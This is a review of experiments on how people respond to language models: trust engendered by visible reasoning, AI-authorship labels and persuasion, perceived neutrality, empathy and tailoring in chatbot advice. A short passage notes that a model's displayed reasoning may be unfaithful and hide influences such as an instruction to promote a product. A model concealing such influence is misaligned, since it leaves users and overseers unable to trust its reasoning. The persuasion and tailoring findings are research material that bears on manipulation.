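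Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who knew the basics but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, were right. The participants were in five groups of 25.

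| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the full reasoning, and accepted right answers more often with it. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is the paper's measure of false trust, was lower with the full reasoning (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that visible reasoning persuades people without informing them.

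People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments for and against the answer, perhaps because these draw attention to possible faults. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point improvement over the answer alone could easily be due to chance. The results for people with different levels of knowledge come from even smaller samples. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged the answer correctly 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with the full reasoning. We wouldn't expect this improvement if reasoning helped only people who could check it.

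People may have been reacting to how confused the reasoning looked. They rated the full reasoning as unhelpful for understanding the answer in 43.5% of cases. In those cases, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. Confused reasoning may therefore be a useful warning even to someone who can't follow the mathematics. The hiring experiment used a tidied version of Gemini's reasoning, which could have removed such warnings. That might explain why the two studies differ, but neither tested this, and their tasks were also very different.

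Visible reasoning is faithful if it correctly shows how the model arrived at its answer, and current evidence gives little reason to assume that it does. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which models' reasoning did not reliably do this. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the original text. Even with the original text, readers misjudge how the steps are connected. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from a model's reasoning to see which ones changed a later sentence. When 80 people tried to pick the influential sentence from four options, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The test was demanding because the influential sentence could be filler such as "let me break this down step by step", so the result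 is better evidence that people misread the process than that the reasoning is false. Readers can still use unfaithful reasoning to check an answer, just as they can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. But they can't rely on it to reveal other influences on the answer, such as an instruction to promote a particular product.

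## What people believe about the source of an argument

Readers may respond differently to the same argument depending on whether they think a person or a machine wrote it. Researchers test this by giving everyone text from a model but telling some readers that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. With written messages about policy, this made no detectable difference to how far opinions moved. In different experiments with conversations, labeling the source as an AI made no difference, increased persuasion, or nearly halved it. These results make most sense if people react to how neutral and well informed they think the source is, which can vary with the subject.

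### Labels on written messages

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A model wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They told some participants that the information came from "an expert AI model" and others that it came from "a policy expert". The rest saw no label.

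Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. The study had no control group without a message, but this doesn't affect the comparison between labels, because any drift in ratings should be the same for all three groups.

Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96). The comparison with no label matters more for laws that require labels on AI text, because text written by people would usually carry none. Even at the unfavourable end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the rise:

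1.73 / 9.74 = 18%

Disbelief can't explain the result, since 94.6% of the AI group and 89.3% of the human group believed their label. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded those who didn't, the AI label's disadvantage against the human one grew to 1.82 points (interval from 3.74 less to 0.10 more). This is weak evidence of a small preference for human experts. But it meant removing 57 people from the human group and only 29 from the AI group, which left the groups slightly less comparable than they were after random assignment. Older participants also responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one, a difference that was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

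Earlier research had given good reason to expect a larger penalty. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), readers in one experiment judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. Because readers can think less of a source and still accept what it says, studies that ask people how persuasive a message is may find a penalty that studies of belief change do not.

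However, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, and strong arguments only partly offset the effect.

### Labels in conversations about conspiracy theories

A conversation gives people more opportunity to react to their partner. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also had the model write in either a neutral or a more human-like style.

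Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayesian analysis comparing how well two statistical models account for the data. It favoured the model without labels or style by more than 500,000 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence against a small effect of the label alone, because the analysis also penalised the other model for including style and every interaction between label, style and type of belief.

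The researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Dropout was also higher in the expert group (47.5%) than in the AI group (42.7%), though the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind. In Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025), Boissin said that the source label did not limit persuasion in this setting, but that this doesn't mean sources never matter.

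*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and got a different result. The final sample was 554 people in Britain and the United States with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. In the two treated groups, Claude Sonnet 4 argued with each participant for three rounds against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. An active control group talked about experiences with the fire department.

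For the human label, Ballot and colleagues invented a communication student, a journalist and a trainee social worker, each with a backstory. They added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 12.9 with the human one, and rose by 0.8 in the control group. They had predicted a larger fall with the AI label.

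One weakness is that they excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human. Nobody in the AI group faced an equivalent test. About 182 people remained in the human-label group, so if the 87 had stayed and hadn't changed their minds at all, the group's average fall would have been

12.9 × 182 / (182 + 87) = 8.7 points

The gap between the labels would then shrink from 5.9 points to 1.6. This assumption is pessimistic, because people who suspected an AI would probably have changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to one, which would make the gap about 4 points. The human label probably helped, but by less than 5.9 points.

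### Why people may argue less with a machine

Ballot and colleagues expected an advantage for the AI label partly because people may argue back less when they don't feel pressed by another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments with this result, which Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told them their partner was either an AI chatbot or another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued for the opposite of the participant's initial position.

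People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and they ended up more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to convince an AI because they think it can't change its mind, and that making fewer counterarguments leaves them more open to the case they are hearing. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said this was because an AI can't really hold an opinion, or because programmers have fixed its position in advance.

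The last step is plausible because people who state objections also remind themselves why they held their view. A person who thinks "that isn't true for shift workers" but doesn't type it may drop the objection, and the model won't have to answer it. People may also feel that they have lost when they give way to another person, which is less of a concern when they are arguing with a model.

Random assignment supports the claim that the label caused people to argue less and change their minds more. It doesn't establish that arguing less led them to change their minds, since people who find a case convincing will also raise fewer objections. A stronger test would tell some participants that the AI can revise its opinion, then check whether they argue more and change their minds less. Tomaino's summary doesn't describe such a test, and it gives only the direction of the effects, not their size.

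Other evidence on this chain is mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that debaters who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view (interval 3% to 83%). They were asked about this belief after the debate, so losing the argument may have made them suspect a machine. Ballot and colleagues asked participants how much they had looked for flaws and thought of objections, and found no clear difference between the labels. If anything, people objected slightly more to the AI. The questions covered silent objections as well as typed ones, so people may type fewer objections to an AI even if they think of just as many.

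### Whether AI seems objective

People may also listen more readily to an AI because they don't think it is on the other side. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants read an argument against their own position on a policy. Everyone read the same message, but the researchers told some participants that it came from people and others that it came from an AI.

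When participants thought an AI had written the opposing case, they were more open to it, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile towards people on the other side. Participants regarded AI as better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. These outcomes measure willingness to listen, which might lead to a change of opinion, rather than change of opinion itself. Tormala points out that the research didn't address whether the information was accurate, and that misinformation could spread more easily if people are just as open to false messages from an AI.

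In Ballot and colleagues' study, participants rated the supposed human's neutrality 0.68 points higher than the AI's on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of neutrality went with a 5.65-point larger fall in belief. Multiplying the two gives about 3.8 points, or roughly two thirds of the difference in belief change between the labels. However, participants rated neutrality only after the conversation, so the change in their beliefs may have influenced their ratings.

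DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, avoided this difficulty by directly changing how neutral the model seemed to participants. They selected 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

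Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

The interval for this 28% reduction runs from 16% to 40%. The researchers chose people who held a misconception, so some of the 1.20-point fall in ratings may be regression to the mean rather than persuasion. If so, the warning removed more than 28% of the real persuasion. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 22.1% completely reversed their view with the warning, compared with 34.4% without it.

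DiGiuseppe and Robison also used a model to compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more, argued more, and showed little sign of ignoring or dismissing the AI. This fits part of Tomaino's account, since beliefs about an AI changed how much people argued with it. But here people argued because they thought the AI was against them, even though it was still a machine. Seeing a chatbot as fixed in its views may discourage people from arguing only while they also see it as harmless.

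### Crediting a model with intelligence or feelings

Beliefs about what sort of mind a model has may also affect whether people accept its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Half were about intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and half about experience, such as fear, happiness and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

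The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their choice. The advice came from earlier participants' answers, so it was right only about 62% of the time. When the advice differed from their answer, people switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy hardly improved.

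People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence followed its advice more often. Those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched to its advice in roughly 3 more of every 100 disagreements. People who credited it with a greater capacity for experience, such as feeling emotions, followed its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an AI with emotions may seem biased or unpredictable on factual questions.

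People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious tended to trust its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25) but to follow it slightly less (−0.10). Someone who had measured only trust might have concluded that these people relied on ChatGPT more. The researchers didn't randomly assign any of these beliefs, so other differences between people might explain the correlations. The task was also about population figures, to which an adviser's ability to feel has little relevance. It might matter more to someone asking for advice about a divorce.

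### What could reconcile the results

The experiments that varied the label differ in several ways at once.

| Experiments | Exchange | Subject | Supposed human source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | One message | Little-discussed policies | Policy expert | No clear difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Two-round conversation | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | "Expert" | No clear difference |
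| Tomaino | Conversation | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI label persuaded more |
| Stanford | One message | Policies the reader opposed or favoured | People | AI label increased openness |
| Ballot and colleagues | Three-round conversation | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human label persuaded more |

Conversations produced all three kinds of result, so the format can't be the main explanation. Boissin and colleagues found no advantage for the AI label in conversation, although Tomaino's chain should work better there because people can argue out loud.

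Doubts about the label could have hidden an effect in Boissin and colleagues' study. Suppose a human partner's true advantage was 5.9 points, as Ballot and colleagues measured, and people who suspected their partner was an AI reacted as if they knew it was. If 45% to 79% of the expert group believed their partner was a person, the measured difference would fall to between 2.6 and 4.6 points. With 955 participants and answers as varied as in Ballot and colleagues' AI group, the margin of error would be about 2 points either way. The experiment would therefore probably have detected a difference of 4.6 points but could have missed one of 2.6. Doubt can't explain the null result with written messages, where nearly everyone believed the label.

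The choice of human source seems to matter more. An expert has the knowledge that people expect from an AI, so replacing one with the other changes little. A fellow participant who insists on evening exercise has no special knowledge and may just want to win the argument, so an AI may well seem informed and impartial by comparison. The human partners in Ballot and colleagues' study weren't medical experts either, but their backstories gave them a harmless reason for the conversation, such as practising how to discuss complicated topics as a journalist.

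The topic of the argument matters too. Ballot and colleagues argue that people pay more attention to who is advising them about health because it is personally important, and that public opinion of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier study. People who distrust the COVID-19 vaccine may also see a chatbot that defends it as a mouthpiece for large companies or official opinion, though the researchers didn't test this. That would explain why an AI label lowered perceived neutrality in their study, while participants in Lu and her colleagues' study saw AI as the less biased source.

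Perceived neutrality is the best supported of these explanations, because persuasion fell when DiGiuseppe and Robison lowered it for randomly assigned participants. If the explanation is right, an AI label should make an argument more persuasive when the alternative source is an opponent with an obvious motive, make it less persuasive when people think the AI has taken a side, and make little difference when the alternative is a respected expert. Testing this would take an experiment that varied both the subject and the supposed human source.

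### What disclosure can and cannot do

Without a label, people can't easily tell whether a person or an AI wrote a message. In Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled group, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. People may want to know the source even if it doesn't change their opinion, for example to judge whether a hundred similar comments show real public support. An AI label can also make people feel less heard, according to research that Boissin and colleagues cite.

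Labels can reduce belief when AI-generated material serves as evidence. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations and made people less willing to share the posts. A realistic image of a flooded street supports a claim about a flood only if it is a photograph, so learning that an AI made it removes the reason to believe the claim. Learning who wrote an argument about drug imports, however, doesn't change how good the argument is.

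Disclosure therefore offers little protection against a misleading but well-argued text. The reader still has to check whether the claims are true and what the model left out. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of the European Union's AI Act, which requires labels on AI-generated content. Their results suggest that such labels will barely change how much policy arguments persuade people. A label might even make a one-sided case more convincing when people see AI as less biased than a person, as in the experiments by Lu and her colleagues, or see little point in arguing with it, as in Tomaino's.

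Telling people whose side a model favours had a clearer effect, but it reduced persuasion by only about a quarter. The warning also did harm. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the model was instructed to be truthful and was correcting economic misconceptions, so people who read the warning kept more of their mistaken beliefs. They also trusted AI less in general. A politician who wants voters to ignore accurate corrections could use the same warning.

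## Feeling understood, and whether it raises trust and acceptance

Replies from language models often make people feel more understood than replies from other people do. This feeling can explain why people also accept what models tell them only if it raises trust and trust makes people more willing to accept advice. Randomized experiments have shown that a model's replies can make people feel heard. There is much less evidence that this feeling raises trust, and the existing evidence suggests that people trust a model mainly because it seems capable. In the experiments that measured both trust and acceptance, one often changed without the other.

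### What makes a reply feel understanding

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply from either an AI or another person, and the researchers told them, sometimes falsely, which had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. These effects are causal because the researchers randomly assigned both the reply and the stated author.

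In a news release from the University of Southern California, USC (2024), Wakslak says the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled each other out. The rating of a correctly labelled AI reply can be written as

H + m − l

where H is the rating of a correctly labelled human reply, m is the gain from the AI's wording and l is the loss from the AI label. If m and l are about equal, the result is about H. The actual ratings fit this. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when the labels were accurate. The AI's advantage therefore appeared only when people didn't know they were reading an AI's words, which is unusual in ordinary use of a chatbot. People with a favourable view of AI showed a smaller penalty for the label.

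Yin and her colleagues then had other people rate the content of the replies. The AI focused on emotional support and mostly avoided practical suggestions, while human writers were more likely to give too many. The AI was also better at detecting which emotions people felt.

*Do people want empathy from AI?* gives an example of when this could matter. A researcher has praised a paper to colleagues, and a journal then rejects it without review. A friend might immediately suggest another journal. A reply that makes the researcher feel heard would more likely start by naming the embarrassment as well as the disappointment, then say that both make sense after so much work, and leave the choice of journal for later. Naming the embarrassment, which is less obvious, shows that the writer has read the message closely. Holding back advice avoids the impression that the writer wants to get the problem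 out of the way.

This explanation of how the replies work is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The AI and human replies differed in many ways at once, and the researchers did not, for example, add practical suggestions to the AI's replies to see whether people then felt less heard.

### Why people still choose a human

Yin and her colleagues assigned replies to people, but in everyday life people choose whom to ask. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave participants that choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from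 that source. They did this 16 or 20 times, with a new situation each time. The last column of the table shows how much higher they rated the AI's replies on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Authors of the human replies | Chose the human deck | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 online workers | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
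| 195 students | Crisis responders and highly rated online writers | 62.1% | 0.21 |

The AI's lead was about three quarters smaller in a study where skilled writers wrote the human replies. That study also used different situations, half of them happy, and different AI replies, so the quality of the human writing may not explain the whole change. Still, much of the AI's advantage elsewhere probably comes from comparing it with people who aren't especially good at this kind of writing.

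Unlike in the earlier experiment, AI replies were still rated higher when everyone knew who had written each reply. The newer replies, from GPT-4o, may have been better, or people may have become more comfortable with AI. The higher ratings could also result from letting people choose, because they saw an AI reply only when they had asked for one, and they may have asked in situations where they thought it would help. The difference in ratings is therefore weaker evidence of causation than the results from randomly assigned replies.

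The ratings also measure something slightly different from perceived understanding. In the two student studies, Wenger and colleagues asked readers whether the reply made them feel comforted, cared for and validated, and combined the three answers into a "feeling heard" score. None of the questions was about whether the writer had understood the situation, so a kind but generic reply could score well.

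Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, rating its effort 0.78 points higher in the first student study. Each extra point of perceived effort was associated with a feeling-heard score 0.91 points higher. Apparent effort may make people feel heard because it suggests that someone took their problem seriously. But participants rated effort and feeling heard right after reading the reply, so liking the reply may have led them to rate its effort more highly.

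In the fourth study, 148 people described situations from their own lives and chose who should answer. Wenger and colleagues conclude from all four studies that people prefer human empathy even though they rate the AI's higher. The preference was mild. Participants in the first three studies still chose the AI 38% to 43% of the time, perhaps partly out of curiosity. But it shows that a good reply isn't enough to make people prefer its source. Some people may want to know that another person has spent time on their problem, which better wording can't provide.

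### Whether feeling understood raises trust

To test whether feeling understood causes trust, researchers have to make a model seem more or less understanding. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* by giving instructions to Google's Gemini 2.0. They distinguished cognitive empathy, working out what someone thinks or feels, from affective empathy, sharing the feeling. A reply with cognitive empathy might point out that someone seems more worried about letting a friend down than about the argument itself. A reply with affective empathy might say how sad the story is.

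In the experiment, 57 people talked with versions of the chatbot that had minimal, medium or maximal levels of each kind of empathy. Another 58 talked with versions that varied in warmth and competence. Everyone had 18 interactions and rated the chatbot after every two. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed from the minimal to the maximal level of each trait.

| Trait the researchers increased | Trust | Perceived competence | Perceived cognitive empathy |
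|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.80 | +0.31 |
| Affective empathy | No clear change | No clear change | +0.46 |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.40 | +1.33 |
| Competence | +2.31 | +2.97 | +1.02 |

Instructions to show more cognitive empathy raised trust by half a point, but this may not have been because users felt understood. The same instructions raised perceived competence more than perceived cognitive empathy. Instructions to share the user's feelings made the model seem at least as good at grasping what users thought and felt, but didn't clearly raise trust.

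A rough calculation shows that competence could explain the whole gain. In the competence experiment, trust rose by about 0.78 points for each point of perceived competence:

2.31 / 2.97 = 0.78

If the same rate applied to the cognitive-empathy instructions, their effect on perceived competence alone would have raised trust by

0.80 × 0.78 = 0.62 points

The actual rise was 0.50. This result can be explained without an effect of feeling understood, but the calculation uses a rate from different participants, so it can't rule one out. For warmth, the same method predicts about 0.31 of the 0.60 points, so friendliness itself may have added some trust.

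The table also suggests that the connection can run in the other direction, and in many conversations people may feel understood because they got useful help. A more competent chatbot seemed a full point better at understanding what users thought and felt, although nobody had told it to be more empathetic. Similarly, when AI persuaders had to write briefly, people felt less informed and less understood. An answer that addresses what someone asked is good evidence that the AI understood the question.

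Most of the gains in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment came between the minimal and medium levels. Raising competence from medium to maximal increased trust by 0.34 points, but the same change in warmth or cognitive empathy did not increase it. Ordinary assistants are probably well above the minimal level already, so making them more empathetic may not raise trust much. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 21, and they chatted about topics the researchers assigned.

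Labeling advice as coming from AI can make it seem less empathetic and less trustworthy. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice with different stated authors. They rated advice with an AI label as less empathetic than advice with a human label, by 0.27 standard deviations, and less reliable, by 0.28. The label didn't change how easy they found the advice to understand, so they weren't rating AI advice lower on everything. The label caused both drops, but the experiment can't show that the advice seemed less reliable because it seemed less empathetic. People may think that AI is worse at both care and medicine.

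### Telling a chatbot more

People can also show trust by what they tell a chatbot. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American users who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. The users described empathy as understanding, resonating with someone's feelings, caring, expressing concern and helping. Most thought AI couldn't resonate or care as people do.

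Even so, users said that the chatbot's detailed understanding of their situation, and its help, had led them to reveal more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. Someone who wants advice about a debt gets a better answer by giving the amounts, and each useful answer is a reason to add more detail, whether or not the person believes that the chatbot cares. A notice reminding users that AI has no feelings might therefore do little to make them more careful, because most of these users already thought so.

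The interviews are good evidence of how people explain their own behaviour, but they can't establish its cause. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers deliberately recruited people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Users who badly needed help may have disclosed more for that reason, and then felt understood because their detailed messages allowed detailed replies.

Cao and colleagues also describe earlier research by Lee and others in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. This is more direct evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect disclosure. But people can respond to a chatbot's disclosures with their own whether or not they feel understood. Disclosure also doesn't establish trust in a chatbot's claims, since someone who tells it about a health problem may still doubt what it says about taxes.

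### Warmth, references to the user's background and the experts' budget

In their flood-protection experiment, Yazan and colleagues tested whether friendliness and personal references make people more willing to accept an assistant's case against a budget that experts had recommended. The assistant, GPT-5.4, used the same counterarguments with everyone. It answered each question with one sentence, then three bullet points and a suggestion to reconsider the budget.

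The warm assistant opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The tailored one said it would explain the answer in terms of the participant's background, then used analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both changes and some got neither. Before and after the conversation, the researchers asked participants how confident they were in the experts, from 0 to 100, and whether they would approve the budget. They counted a fall in confidence as persuasion and a switch from approval to rejection as reliance on the assistant.

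| Assistant | Confidence in the experts, before and after | Fall in points | Approvers who switched to rejection | Emotional trust | Competent trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 66.5, 55.0 | 11.5 | 60.3% | 4.60 | 5.09 |
| Neutral, tailored | 67.3, 62.9 | 4.4 | 54.2% | 4.44 | 4.80 |
| Warm, not tailored | 66.6, 62.6 | 4.0 | 57.5% | 4.56 | 4.87 |
| Warm, tailored | 68.7, 60.5 | 8.2 | 56.4% | 4.47 | 4.79 |

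The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Yazan and colleagues' main statistical model estimates that warmth alone reduced persuasion by 7.16 points compared with the plain assistant, and tailoring alone by 7.06. If the two reductions simply added up, the warm and tailored assistant would have been about 14 points less persuasive. Instead, the combination recovered 11.25 points:

−7.16 − 7.06 + 11.25 = −2.97

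In a simpler model from the same paper, the estimated difference between the combined and plain assistants was −3.60 points, with an interval from −10.20 to 3.00. This interval includes zero, so the combined assistant was not clearly worse, and there is no sign that it was better.

The two estimates differ because the main model compares people with the same trust ratings, which removes any effect that passes through trust. That effect can be calculated from the paper's other estimates. Together, warmth and tailoring changed emotional trust by −0.10 points and competent trust by −0.27. The model links each point of emotional trust to 2.94 points less persuasion and each point of competent trust to 3.48 points more:

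through emotional trust: −0.10 × −2.94 = 0.3

through competent trust: −0.27 × 3.48 = −0.9

The total is about −0.6 points, which accounts for the difference between −2.97 and −3.60. Little of the estimated effect of warmth or tailoring on persuasion therefore passed through trust. The total isn't evidence that either one reduced trust, because none of the changes in trust was distinguishable from zero.

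The decisions were also similar. The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts by 11.5 points and the warm one by 4.0, but 60.3% of approvers switched with the plain assistant and 57.5% with the warm one. The difference in confidence may have been too small to change a yes-or-no answer.

### Why the two kinds of trust pointed in opposite directions

In this experiment, people with higher competent trust tended to be persuaded more than others with the same level of emotional trust, while people with higher emotional trust tended to be persuaded less than others with the same level of competent trust. People who scored high on one kind of trust usually scored high on the other (a correlation of about 0.77), so the second result doesn't mean that comfortable users were generally hard to persuade.

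Take two people who both rate the assistant's honesty at 5 out of 7. One rates their comfort in relying on it at 4, the other at 6. The model predicts that the more comfortable person will move 5.9 points less (2 × 2.94). For someone one point higher on both scales, the predicted difference is very small:

3.48 − 2.94 = 0.54 points

The balance between the two ratings predicted persuasion. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who feel comfortable with an assistant but have less faith in its integrity may see it as nice but not very able. But participants rated their trust after making the decision, and someone who had just abandoned the experts might call the assistant honest and still feel uneasy about having relied on it.

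The result also didn't carry over to decisions. People with more competent trust were more likely to reject the budget, as one would expect. People with more emotional trust were also slightly more likely to reject it, but that difference was not distinguishable from zero. When two ratings are so closely related, small changes in the data can reverse the sign of one rating's estimated effect, so these results don't show that making users comfortable protects them from persuasion.

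Trust and reliance also diverged among people who reported more familiarity with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt". They gave the assistant lower competent-trust ratings but were more likely to end up agreeing with it, so a trust questionnaire alone would have suggested that they were more cautious. They may have been confident that they could judge its arguments for themselves.

### How much to make of the plain assistant's lead

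Warmth and tailoring could have reduced persuasion for several reasons, none of which Yazan and colleagues tested. Emojis may look out of place in a discussion of flood risk, and the personal analogies added about 21 words to each answer without adding any information about the budget. Extra length can't explain the whole pattern, because tailoring added the same number of words to the warm assistant's answers without making them less persuasive. The researchers suggest that personal references may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one.

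The lead may also be overestimated. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting standardised effects of at least 0.20 for warmth or tailoring alone, but the estimates were about 0.15. When a study has limited power, the effects that reach statistical significance tend to be overestimates. A replication could easily find a smaller lead or none.

The study gives firmer evidence against a large benefit from warmth or tailoring. Warmth changed persuasion by −1.9 points (interval −6.5 to 2.8) and tailoring by −1.7 points (interval −6.4 to 2.9), each averaged over the other feature. Either might still help by a point or two, but a 5-point benefit would be hard to reconcile with these data.

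Nobody asked participants whether they felt understood, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about that feeling. Praise and emojis are signs of friendliness rather than understanding. Using gardening analogies because someone listed gardening as a hobby doesn't show that a chatbot understands their doubts about a flood barrier. The chatbot also had no information about whether participants had approved the budget.

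### Personal references that did change decisions

A similar experiment with more relevant personal information had a different result. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. There was no correct order, since a reasonable investor could prefer any of the three.

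The researchers distinguished two kinds of tailoring. In style-based tailoring, the model adjusted its tone, punctuation and length to the person's personality. In context-based tailoring, it connected its arguments to the person's job, age, income, household and values. For example, it might present a stock as suitable for someone who "would rather own something that lasts". The recommendation and the evidence were the same in every version.

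To measure acceptance, Rahman and colleagues calculated how far each person's ranking was from the model's, by adding up the number of places each stock would have to move:

movement towards the model = distance before − distance after

Suppose someone ranks three stocks B, A, C and the model argues for the order A, B, C. A and B are each one place off, so the distance is 2. If the person adopts the model's ranking, the distance falls to 0 and the movement is 2. The largest possible distance for three stocks is 4.

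| Outcome | Without context-based tailoring | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the model | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Trust in the model's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Trust in the model's morals (0–7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Felt influenced by the model (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Context-based tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking by 24 points, without any detectable change in trust. People noticed that the model had influenced them more, but noticing didn't prevent the influence. An exploratory analysis suggests that any effect on either kind of trust was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. A small increase in trust is still possible, but trust is unlikely to explain the rise in changed rankings.

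The effect on rankings did not appear in participants' ratings of how likely they would be to invest in each stock. These ratings moved towards the model's ranking by about the same amount with and without context-based tailoring (27.6 and 27.4 points). Someone who considers two stocks almost equal can swap them after a very small change of mind, so the rankings may make the effect look more important than it was. The flood experiment found a change in ratings but no detectable change in decisions.

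Style-based tailoring had no reliable effect on rankings, but it was tested less strongly. It raised participants' sense that the model communicated in a way that suited them by only 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, while context-based tailoring raised their sense that the advice fitted their situation by 2.18. A more noticeable match in style might have a larger effect.

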